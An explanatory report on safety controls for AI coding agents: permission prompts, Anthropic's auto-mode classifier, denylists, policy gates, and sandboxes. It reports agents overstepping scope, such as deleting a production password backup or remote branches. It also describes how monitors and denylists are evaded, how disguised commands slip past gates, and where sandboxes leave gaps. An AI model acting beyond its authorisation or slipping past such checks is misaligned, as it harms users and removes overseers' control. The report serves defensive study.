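When Claude Code first shipped, it could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users accepted about 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. This effect, called approval fatigue, appeared within weeks.

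Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests that they push back on decisions they stop to read. The high acceptance rate alone does not prove that users are careless, because most of the commands they are asked to approve are harmless.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and the testers caught six that it missed.

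The testers weren't risking their own code, so a developer protecting a production database might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing the prompts with its classifier. But the decline over long sessions fits what the company had already seen in its usage data.

Many users also weaken the permission checks. In June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without an approval prompt. Many of these rules covered every shell command, or every program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

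One remedy is to ask users for approval less often. When Anthropic added a sandbox that blocked network access and writes outside the workspace, prompts fell by 84%. Experienced users also avoid prompts by approving actions automatically, which they do about twice as often as new users, but they interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting protects them only if they notice a problem before the damage happens.

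### Asking a second model

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces the user in most of these decisions. A proposed action passes through the following steps:

1. The harness allows tools that only read, along with anything the user's own narrow rules permit. It sets aside rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later through version control.
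3. It sends everything else to the classifier. A quick first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reasons about the case before deciding.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness turns to the user.

The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It also removes tool results, so text injected there never reaches the classifier directly. A separate probe scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

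Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary tool calls by its employees, on real overeager actions and on invented attempts to steal data. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help with the task but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and it tried to delete branches on the remote server.

| Stage | Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Data-theft attempts missed (of 1,000) |
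|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. If misses were independent, a 17% miss rate would mean about a 61% chance (1 − 0.83^5) that at least one of five overeager actions in a session got through. In practice, misses probably cluster, because a classifier that misreads a request once is likely to misread it again. That would lower the chance of any miss in a given session, but a session with one miss would tend to have several. The 17% estimate is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

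In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to the agent overwriting the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix outweighed its benefits.

Later tests gave better results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the findings to give the classifier more information about its surroundings. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without added safeguards,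 so the classifier could have made little difference. The comparable mode in Codex made a larger one, reducing attack success against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode is now the default on every plan, and that a code repository's settings cannot switch a user into it.

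The classifier treats the user's messages as its evidence of consent, so it shares the weakness that Anthropic's phishing test exposed. In the experiments for *Ajar* (2026), auto mode allowed every tested call when the user's message contained the instruction to make it.

An independent test found much higher miss rates. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. They compared each action with a reference answer that defined the permitted targets. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of the permitted ones. Codex's approved 93% and blocked 10%, and Qwen Code's approved 80% and blocked 31%. These results gave no significant evidence that the checkers could tell out-of-scope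 actions from permitted ones.

Much of the gap between these figures and Anthropic's 17% probably comes from different definitions of a violation. An employee had refused each of Anthropic's 52 actions, or someone had flagged it afterwards. In the test by Yang and colleagues, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output, such as one allowing the user to delete only their own files.

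Giving the checkers stronger models did not reliably help. The checkers for Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the second-stage requests, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134 of 224 authorised actions.

### Comparing the command with a list

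Coding agents commonly sort commands into three groups. Commands on a denylist must never run, those on an allowlist may run without a check, and all others go to the user or a classifier. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) argue that the denylist provides most of the protection, because users approve nearly everything that reaches them.

A denylist blocks commands by matching their text, but an operating system usually offers many ways to produce the same harmful effect. One project's denylist blocked six common commands that could display files of secret settings, but it let through many others that could display the same files.

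Chen and Lin built a tool called ShellSieve to find such gaps in denylists. A language model suggests operations that a denylist's author apparently wanted to block, and other commands that might perform them. ShellSieve runs the commands in a sandbox and compares the changes they make. If a command that the list allows has the same effect as one it blocks, the list is fragile.

Between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 real denylists from GitHub were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass counted. The test covered only seven kinds of file operation, so it did not measure gaps in rules about network access. Some list writers had overlooked obscure commands, while others had deliberately left out a versatile command because it also had harmless uses. On average, a list would need 217 more commands to block the operations it targeted.

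Auto mode had the same problem in the list Claude Code uses to recognise allow rules that could run arbitrary code. Claude Code sets those rules aside so that the classifier still checks the commands. The list omitted a standard text-processing utility that can also start other programs, so a user's rule allowing that utility could let commands skip the classifier. This protection depended on Anthropic naming every command that can run arbitrary code, although the company had warned that any such list would be incomplete. Chen and Lin reported the gap to Anthropic.

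An allowlist fails more safely than a denylist, because a command that someone forgot to list goes to the next check instead of running. But one broad entry can remove that protection, and researchers have found flaws in the allowlists of shipped coding agents.

### Applying a fixed policy to structured actions

A policy is easier to enforce when an action arrives as labelled fields instead of a line of shell text. If a payment request has separate fields for recipient, amount and currency, ordinary software can check each one against a rule, and the same request always gets the same decision.

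*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) proposes a standard called the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a signed record of what an agent may do and the limits on those actions, such as a maximum of $5,000 per payment. Before every tool call, the harness waits while the policy software checks that the passport is active and covers this kind of action, and that the details are within the limits. If any check fails, or no policy exists for the action, the software refuses the call. The median decision took 53 milliseconds, excluding the time to reach the server.

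Uchibeke tested the passport in a public contest where people tried to trick a banking agent into making transfers, and reports that attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0% over 879 attempts. But the 74.6% came from a level whose policy allowed payments to anyone, and the 0% from a level whose policy allowed none, so the comparison barely measures how well the software distinguishes good payments from bad ones.

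A more informative follow-up, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), replayed 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models, with and without the policy check. At the levels that allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models alone made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 runs, or about 0.2%. With the check, they made none in 69,297 runs, and 25,370 payments still went through. The attacks came from 790 contest sessions, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.38% per session.

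Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software, and the test covered one payment tool in a simulated bank. The policy also checks each call separately, so a series of small permitted payments could add up to something the owner never intended. A single permitted payment can be unwanted too. At one level, 809 of 1,293 attack messages led all 14 models to pay the only approved recipient when no check was in place. The policy allows such payments if they meet its other conditions, regardless of why the model makes them.

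### Separating the planner, the gate and the executor

A check is useful only if the action that runs is the one that passed. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, studies a design that ties the two together. It borrows an old rule from accounting, that nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive operation, and divides the work among four roles:

1. The planner proposes an action. It can send a shell command or a structured intent, which is a record that names an operation from a fixed set, the full file paths and the arguments.
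2. The policy gate applies 17 rules and answers allow, ask or deny. If the action involves a prepared file, the gate records a fingerprint calculated from the file's exact bytes and ties the approval to it.
3. The privileged executor recalculates the fingerprint just before it runs the file and refuses if anything has changed. It also marks the approval as used, so that the approval works only once.
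4. The auditor regularly reviews a log of every decision and action, and reports anything unresolved.

The agent cannot write to the gate, the policy or the log. Jing assumes that an attacker fully controls what the agent proposes, and tests the design on 313 cases. They include 117 working attempts to disguise a forbidden action:

| Configuration | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Direct execution, no gate | 98.3% (115) |
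| Gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% (51) |
| Full design | 30.8% (36) |
| Full design with the executor's fingerprint check | 30.8% (36) |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% (9) |

The last drop is due entirely to the sandbox. The gate missed alternative spellings of file paths and similar disguises, but the sandbox limits where a program may write, no matter how the command spells the path. Structured intents avoid many of these disguises, but the full design also accepted shell commands. The fingerprint check made no difference here because these attacks do not alter an approved file. Against attacks that tampered with approvals or approved files, it raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

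The success rates count every "ask" as permission, as if the agent approved its own request, so a careful human reviewer would lower them. Jing also tested three models without a gate, using prompts that told them to require approval for anything dangerous. With "ask" again counted as permission, the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. When Jing repeated each case five times, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

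With the sandbox, the design refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). The gate itself refused none of them. The refusals happened because the gate permitted work in the temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working directory.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the attacks against the real one, 5 of the 66 that gave a clear result took effect (7.6%), but they were not the ones the simulation had predicted. One deleted a file outside the workspace. The simulation had assumed that blocking writes to a location also blocks deletions there, but the real sandbox blocked such deletions only on the disk volume that held the workspace.

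Running the tests also exposed four bugs that reviews of the design had missed:

- The approval covered the description of an action but not the file to be run, so an agent could swap the file after approval. Jing added the fingerprint of the file's bytes.
- The gate assumed that an agent would use an approval once, but the agent could reuse it. Jing made the executor record its use.
- The log lost up to 31.32% of its records when eight processes wrote to it at once. A file lock stopped the losses.
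- A programming error made the gate refuse some valid requests. It was hard to spot because it looked like strictness.

### Permissions that follow the task and the data

A fixed policy usually grants a permission for the whole task, even if the agent needs it for only one step. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system of expiring permissions designed to avoid this. Suppose an agent must add a timeout setting to one source file and then to a second. The agent starts with access to the first file and its test. When it requests access to the second, PORTICO checks a written contract for the task and issues a capability for that file. Once the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the capability and rejects any attempt to use it again.

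In a small controlled test, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its subtask had ended. An otherwise identical system that did not withdraw permissions allowed all ten. This difference follows almost directly from the design, but the two systems completed tasks equally well, which suggests that withdrawing permissions need not make the agent less useful. PORTICO cannot make the agent forget what it has already read, and someone has to write the contract.

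When several agents work together, a gate may also need to check where a request began. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which tracks this by labeling every agent, tool and database. It then applies mandatory access control, which means that fixed rules bind every agent and no agent can change them. In a smart home, for example, a guest might leave a message asking an agent to open the front door, which the agent has permission to do. A gate that checked only the agent's permissions would allow this, but a rule that covers the request's whole path could block it because it came from a guest.

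No attack succeeded against SEAgent in the tests, which included AgentDojo, and it completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. But Ji and colleagues assume that the tools are trustworthy and that agents overstep only when an attacker prompts them to. The second assumption leaves out overeager behaviour.

### What no gate settles

Agents often exceed their instructions even when no one is attacking them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 7,500 trials on 500 harmless tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only backup of a set of production passwords. Three of the four agents deleted the backup. Deleting it looks like part of the job, and a policy that lets the agent delete files in that folder would allow it.

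Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI took out-of-scope actions in 5.4% to 27.7% of trials, depending on the model. OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. On matched tasks, Claude Code never took out-of-scope actions when the prompt stated what the user had agreed to, but did so in 17.1% of trials when the researchers removed that passage.

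Yang and colleagues found that the same information helps the gate. They added a sentence to each request that stated the permitted scope, such as which owner's files the agent could delete, and had the checkers judge the recorded actions again:

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request / scope stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request / scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% / 8% | 42% / 2% |
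| Codex | 92% / 20–26% | 10% / 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% / 20% | 29% / 2% |

When the agents redid the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. Many of the earlier errors therefore came from missing information, which a better classifier could not have supplied.

Some errors remained even with clear rules. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because the harm seemed small or reversible. Other checkers lacked the facts to apply the rule. For example, a command to cancel a job may give only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result. In a common test procedure with the scope stated, showing the checkers those results cut misses on job cancellations from 60% to 4%. But Anthropic hides tool results from its classifier to protect it from injected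 instructions, and showing it those results would weaken that protection.

The scope statements in this experiment came from the benchmark's own answers, so they were complete and correct. A real user has to think of the rule before anything goes wrong. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agent execution and found that every enforcement mechanism assumed an honest policy author and none dealt with mistakes in the policy. Uchibeke likewise says that the zero result in the payment tests applies only to a correctly configured policy. Writing a policy is manageable for payments, where a company can list its approved recipients. It is much harder for a request to tidy a folder, because the right answer depends on what the user would say about each file.

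Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent ask the user whenever the scope is unclear. They did not measure how often it would have to ask, and frequent questions could bring back the approval fatigue that automatic checkers were meant to reduce.

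## How does a sandbox confine the code an agent runs?

A policy gate decides whether a command may start, but a single command can run a lot of other code. Installing a package may run dozens of programs, including scripts written by strangers that nobody on the project has read. A sandbox limits what all of this code can reach. In Jing's tests, adding a sandbox behind the gate stopped most of the disguised attacks that the gate had missed.

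To open a file or contact a server, an ordinary program must make a request, known as a system call, to the operating system's kernel. The kernel either performs the operation or returns an error. Most sandboxes control these requests. Some add rules to the host's own kernel, and others give the code a separate kernel. A sandbox that shares more of the host is usually faster and easier to use, but bugs in more of the host's software could let the code escape.

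### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox runs the code as a normal program on the host, under extra rules that the host's kernel enforces. The code can use the compilers and libraries the developer has already installed, which suits a coding agent.

On macOS, Claude Code and Codex use Seatbelt, a sandbox built into the operating system. The harness starts each command with a profile, a list of rules about which files the command may read or write and which network connections it may make. The kernel checks the command's operations against the profile.

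Linux offers several mechanisms that products combine:

- **Namespaces** give a process its own view of part of the system. A process in a separate mount namespace sees only the folders that someone has placed there. In a separate network namespace, it has no outside connection unless someone supplies one.
- **Bubblewrap** is a small program that sets up namespaces without needing an administrator's rights. It can make the project folder writable and the rest of the disk read-only.
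- **Seccomp** filters system calls by type and by simple arguments. It can block a whole kind of operation, but it cannot check which file a program wants to open, because the call contains only the memory address where the file's name is stored.
- **Landlock** lets a program give up its own access to files and network ports. The program cannot take the access back, and any program it starts inherits the restriction.

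Products change which of these mechanisms they use. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, described Codex's Linux sandbox as using Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex now uses bubblewrap and seccomp, and keeps Landlock as a fallback for compatibility.

Sandboxing agents has been harder on Windows, where InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI found no single mechanism suited to running them safely. The stronger of Codex's two Windows modes therefore combines separate low-privilege user accounts, file permissions and firewall rules. The weaker mode isolates the network less well and cannot enforce every combination of read and write rules.

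In all of these designs, the confined code still makes system calls to the host's kernel. A serious kernel flaw in a permitted call could give the code control of the whole machine, regardless of the sandbox's file rules. Badly chosen exceptions to the sandbox's restrictions can have the same result even without a kernel flaw. Anthropic warns that giving sandboxed code access to the socket that controls Docker, a common container system, effectively gives it access to the host.

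### Containers and gVisor

A container also relies on namespaces, but it comes with its own file system, including the programs and libraries the code needs. The code inside can't access the developer's files unless someone connects a folder to the container. A kernel feature called cgroups can also limit how much memory and processor time the container uses. Tasks that users send to Codex to run in the cloud run in containers that OpenAI manages.

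Containers still share the host's kernel and depend on the software that sets them up. Rashidi describes Leaky Vessels, a 2024 flaw in runc, a program that many container systems use to start containers. Runc left open a reference to a directory on the host, and a specially built container could use it to reach the host's files. The separation between the two file systems depended on no such reference surviving into the container. The developers have patched the flaw. Leaky Vessels did not involve an AI agent, but an agent's sandbox can have the same kind of weakness when it uses the same software.

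gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the code and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that receives the code's system calls and handles most of them itself. It makes a much smaller range of calls to the host, so many flaws in the host's kernel become hard to reach. An attacker would usually have to take over gVisor's kernel before attacking the host's. The drawback is that gVisor has to imitate Linux closely enough for existing software to work. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, note that it can slow down or break build tools that depend on the details of system calls.

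### Virtual machines

A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. The processor keeps the machine's memory separate from the host's, and software called a hypervisor provides virtual disks, network cards and other devices. Code that takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine, and must exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, the virtual devices or the processor to get out.

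A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the devices removed. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud services, is a well-known example. Removing devices makes the machine start faster and leaves less host software for an attacker to target. Firecracker needs the virtualisation features of the host's kernel, which are not always available on a rented server or inside another virtual machine.

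Docker Sandboxes runs agents in microVMs on a developer's own computer. Anthropic lists it as a way to run Claude Code, and Docker's *Codex* gives instructions for running OpenAI's agent in it. Claude Code's cloud sessions run in virtual machines that Anthropic manages.

Anthropic considers a dedicated virtual machine the strongest of the isolation options it documents. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also recommends running agent-written code in isolated environments such as virtual machines, and keeping users in separate environments if their data must not mix. This advice makes the most sense for a company that runs many customers' agents on the same hardware, because if the agents shared a kernel, a single flaw in it could expose all of them to one malicious customer.

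### WebAssembly

A sandbox can instead use WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that browsers and other software can run. A WebAssembly program can use only its own block of memory, and it cannot make system calls. It can act on the outside world only through functions that the runtime (the software running it) provides, so it cannot open a file unless the runtime provides a function for that.

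This arrangement resembles the capabilities described earlier. Most development tools expect a normal operating system, however, so using them requires recompiling them or running a simulated computer inside WebAssembly. A flaw in the runtime could also let the program escape into the runtime's process and use whatever access that process has.

*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that run commands from the coding agents Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a Linux sandbox. One uses WebAssembly, one uses Apple's container software, and the third uses QEMU, which emulates a whole computer. All three give the commands access only to the folders and network hosts that the user allows.

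### What the code shares with the host

The table compares the techniques. Wang and Zheng give the start-up times in milliseconds, but their own benchmarks covered only Docker and Sandlock, so the other times are rough guides.

| Technique | What the code shares with the host | What a flaw in the shared part could mean | Start-up time | Agent product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, and often much of the disk | The code takes over the host | About 30 ms with bubblewrap | Claude Code and Codex on a user's computer |
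| Container | The kernel | The code reaches the host and its other containers | About 300 ms with Docker, run without administrator rights | Codex cloud |
| gVisor | A narrow part of the kernel | The code reaches the host, usually after taking over gVisor's kernel as well | About 200 ms | Google's Agent Sandbox for Kubernetes |
| MicroVM | The hypervisor, a few virtual devices and the hardware | The code leaves the virtual machine and reaches the host | About 100 ms with Firecracker | Docker Sandboxes |
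| Full virtual machine | The hypervisor, more virtual devices and the hardware | The code leaves the virtual machine and reaches the host | Typically seconds or longer | Claude Code cloud sessions |
| WebAssembly | The runtime | The code gains the runtime's access to the host | Very short for a small program, longer for a simulated computer | Willison's prototype |

Start-up time matters most when the harness creates a new sandbox for each command. An agent that runs thirty commands in a minute would wait about nine seconds for Docker containers to start, at 300 milliseconds each, but less than one second for bubblewrap. If one sandbox lasts for the whole session, the delay occurs only once.

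The delay that sandboxing adds to each tool call varies with the product. Unsloth, which makes software for training and running models, reports delays of 50 milliseconds with bubblewrap, 110 with Seatbelt and 164 with MXC, a sandbox that comes with recent versions of Windows 11.

### Installing a package in Claude Code's sandbox

Suppose a developer has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, and Claude needs to install a JavaScript package with the package manager npm. In Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, the process works roughly as follows:

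1. **Permission.** The user can let sandboxed commands run without approval or keep the usual prompts. In either mode, the harness starts npm inside Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux.
2. **Reading.** By default, npm can read almost the whole computer except for certain blocked folders. Unless the user blocks more of them, this can include private files that have nothing to do with the project.
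3. **Writing.** npm can write to the current working folder and everything below it, so it can install the package there. It cannot change files elsewhere, such as a cache in the user's home folder, unless the settings allow it.
4. **Network access.** npm's connections go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the name of each site.
5. **Child processes.** The package may come with an installation script, which may start a compiler or another program. All of these inherit npm's restrictions, because the operating system applies them to every process that npm starts.
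6. **Refusal.** If a script tries to change a file outside the permitted folders, the operating system blocks it and npm may report an error. Claude then looks at the failure and may try the command again outside the sandbox, but only after going through the normal permission process.

The limits hold whether or not the package is malicious. A hostile installation script cannot change the user's shell settings, but it can read any file left open to it and alter the project's source code. The network rules determine whether it can send what it reads to an attacker, so Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs to isolate both files and the network. Without network isolation, code could send out the user's private keys, and without file isolation, it could change the system in a way that gives it network access.

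If a blocked command can be retried outside the sandbox, the user has to judge whether that is safe. A request to run npm outside the sandbox could mean that npm needs its cache, or that a malicious script in a package tried to change something it shouldn't. The two may look much the same in a permission prompt, and approving the second would give the script the user's full access. Allowing access to one extra folder is safer, and Anthropic recommends it over exempting a tool from the sandbox. Administrators can also disable the retry option.

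Some settings weaken the sandbox in ways that are easy to miss during normal work. Claude Code combines the extra folders that company, user and project settings make writable, so a project can allow writes to folders the company did not include. If the sandbox cannot start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. A company that depends on the sandbox has to change this default so that commands fail instead.

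### What the sandbox leaves out

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. In its November 2026 documentation, Anthropic lists Bash, PowerShell and the Monitor tool as covered. Other parts of a session run directly on the host:

- Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules that the harness enforces, not the operating system's sandbox.
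- MCP servers run with whatever access the user's account gives them.
- So do hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points in a session.
- When Claude controls the screen, it uses the real desktop, and the user approves access to each app.

An injected instruction could therefore avoid the sandbox by using an MCP server instead of a shell command. For this reason, Anthropic says that the built-in sandbox is not enough for fully unattended work. It offers a research preview of a separate runtime that puts the whole Claude Code process, including its file tools, hooks and MCP servers, inside the same kind of sandbox.

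This runtime also blocks writes to some project files that other software may later run or trust, such as Git hooks (scripts that Git starts automatically) and the project's list of MCP servers. On macOS, Seatbelt checks these rules at every write, so they also protect a repository that Claude creates during the session. On Linux, the same settings can give weaker protection, because the runtime lists the protected files only once, at the start, and does not cover anything created later.

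Even with complete local isolation, Claude Code sends the user's prompts and the files Claude reads to Anthropic or another company that hosts the model, so isolation does not keep the project private from that company.

### How Codex's defaults compare

Codex turns its sandbox on by default, while Claude Code leaves it to the user or company to enable. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends that, in a folder under version control, Codex be allowed to edit files and run commands inside the workspace but have to ask before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. For a folder without version control, where mistakes are harder to undo, it recommends starting in read-only mode.

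| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in sandbox | Off until someone enables it | On |
| Where commands can write | The working folder | The workspace and temporary folders |
| What commands can read | Most of the computer | Most of the computer |
| Network access for commands | The user approves each new site | Off unless the user allows it |
| Built-in file tools | Outside the sandbox | Under the same limits as commands |
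| When the sandbox cannot work as configured | Runs commands anyway, with a warning, if the sandbox cannot start | Refuses to run a command if it cannot enforce the rules |

Codex also makes parts of the workspace read-only, including the *.git* folder, where Git stores its history and hooks, and the folders that hold Codex's settings. This prevents a command from planting a hook that would later run outside the sandbox. However, committing also writes to the *.git* folder, so it may require approval.

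The two products have some of the same gaps. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that programs Codex starts, such as package managers and test runners, inherit the sandbox's limits. But separate rules apply to MCP servers, connected apps, browser control, and commands that the user approves to run outside the sandbox.

OpenAI is moving from a few fixed modes to permission profiles, which let users set rules for particular folders and files. A profile could make the project writable, hide the files that contain its passwords, and block reading almost everywhere else. More specific rules usually override broader ones, and a denial takes precedence when two rules cover the same path. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) presents the sandbox as a way to run commands on the user's own machine within limits the user controls.

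Built-in sandboxes are now common among coding agents. Cornelißen (2026), in *Agenten-Sandbox*, reports that GitHub Copilot and Cursor have them too.

### Fewer permission prompts

A sandbox can reduce interruptions because the user approves an area once and the agent can then work inside it. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, which would take a session from 50 prompts to about eight.

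*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user for approval. A reviewing model approved 713 of the 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer approach in four of the rejected cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

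Both figures come from companies measuring their own staff and products, and the figures are counts of interruptions, not of prevented attacks. But fewer prompts could make the remaining ones more useful, since testers in Anthropic's experiment became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as they saw more prompts. A sandbox also gives users less reason to turn off every protection to avoid interruptions, which Trębacz and colleagues describe as a real risk of frequent prompts.

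### Sandlock, a process sandbox designed for agents

Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for a developer who runs many short commands and has no administrator rights. They assume an attacker may control the code inside the sandbox or the data it reads. They trust the host's kernel, Sandlock's supervisor and the agent software that starts it. They do not try to stop attacks on the kernel, side channels (leaks through clues such as timing), attackers who already have special privileges, or deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources.

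Sandlock divides its rules by when it can apply them. Some are fixed before a program starts, such as which folders the program may write to. Landlock and seccomp enforce these inside the kernel, with little overhead. Other decisions depend on what the program does as it runs, such as which server it tries to contact. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and passes it to the supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox.

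The supervisor has to prevent the program from changing a request after the check. Suppose a program asks to connect to a permitted server. If the supervisor approved the call and let the kernel continue, another part of the program could replace the address before the kernel read it. Sandlock's supervisor therefore copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. Sandlock blocks any operation it cannot check safely.

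The agent's harness can also tighten the rules while a command is running. For example, a package installation needs network access, but the tests that follow may not. When Sandlock detects that the test program is starting, the harness can remove network access for the rest of the run. Wang and Zheng stress that recognising a program by name is not a security boundary, since hostile code can rename the program. The name only indicates when to apply a restriction, which the kernel and supervisor then enforce.

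Sandlock can also run a task as a series of separately confined stages that pass data through one-way pipes. One stage might read private files without network access, while another uses the network without access to those files. The Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL can use this to enforce the separation each requires at the operating system level. But a compromised stage can still send misleading or private data through a permitted pipe, so the system also needs rules about the data itself.

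Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a workstation with a six-core processor and 8 GB of memory:

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start and run a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 44 times Sandlock's time |
| Write requests per second in the database Redis | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the unconfined rate |
| Median round trip for a small network message | 20 μs | 55 μs, with the supervisor checking each message | 19 μs |

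The extra 35 microseconds would hardly matter when an agent calls an online model, which takes at least a tenth of a second, but could slow a program that exchanges many small messages. Python, Node and two common build and test tools ran unmodified once the researchers gave them access to their temporary folders.

There is much less evidence on Sandlock's security than on its speed. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file or contact a forbidden server, and all ten gave the expected result. These checks show that the basic rules work, but not how well Sandlock resists someone trying to get around them. Sandlock also needs Linux 6.12 or later, and its memory limits are weaker than those of cgroups against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine. Wang and Zheng recommend using a microVM instead for hostile customers on shared hardware.

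### Sandboxes that can undo changes

A normal sandbox cannot help if an agent deletes an important file that it has permission to delete. Most of the agents that Qu and colleagues tested deleted a password backup from a folder they had to tidy. A sandbox that can undo changes can reverse such a mistake, even when nobody wrote a rule against it.

Sandlock does this with copy-on-write storage. When a command changes a file, Sandlock saves the new version in a separate layer and leaves the original unchanged. The command reads the new version, so its later steps work normally. When the command finishes, the harness can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. In the backup example, the deletion would appear in the list of changes, and the original file would still exist.

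YoloFS builds a similar idea into the file system. Rashidi reports that its designers studied 290 public reports of misuse in 13 agent frameworks. They found that users often had to choose between giving the agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. YoloFS stages changes so that users can see their effects, and keeps snapshots for correcting mistakes afterwards.

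Staging also lets the user review the result of many commands at once. This may work better than a series of prompts, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single permission requests. But a long list of changed files could become as tiring as the prompts, and a user may not notice one deleted backup among hundreds of harmless deletions.

Saving the whole sandbox before each action would often be too slow. DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the previous snapshot, which cuts the time to save or restore a state to less than 10 milliseconds, according to Rashidi. At that speed, a hundred snapshots would add less than a second to a session, so a harness could save the state before every command instead of guessing which ones are dangerous.

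A transactional sandbox groups an agent's actions so that either all of them take effect or none do. If an installation fails halfway through, for example, the sandbox can restore the state from before the installation began. Rashidi describes one design that, in its developers' own tests, intercepted 100% of high-risk commands and rolled back 100% of the time.

The interception result is hard to generalise, because a sandbox can intercept only the commands it recognises as risky. Most of the denylists that Chen and Lin tested failed to recognise risky commands. Rashidi points out that none of the isolation papers in the survey tested its own defence against such bypasses. Taking a snapshot before every command would avoid the problem for changes to files inside the sandbox.

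Rolling back cannot recall a sent email, cancel a payment or undo the leak of a password. It can also cause new mistakes, because an agent restored to a point before it made a payment may have no record of the payment and make it again. Wang and Zheng cite ACRFence, a 2026 paper showing that attackers can exploit the rollback process.

Wang and Zheng suggest extending Sandlock so that it holds outgoing web requests until the harness accepts a stage's changes. This could work for a final action, such as publishing a report, but it would not work for a package installation, which has to receive files from the package registry before it can continue.

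## How are an agent's network access and credentials limited?

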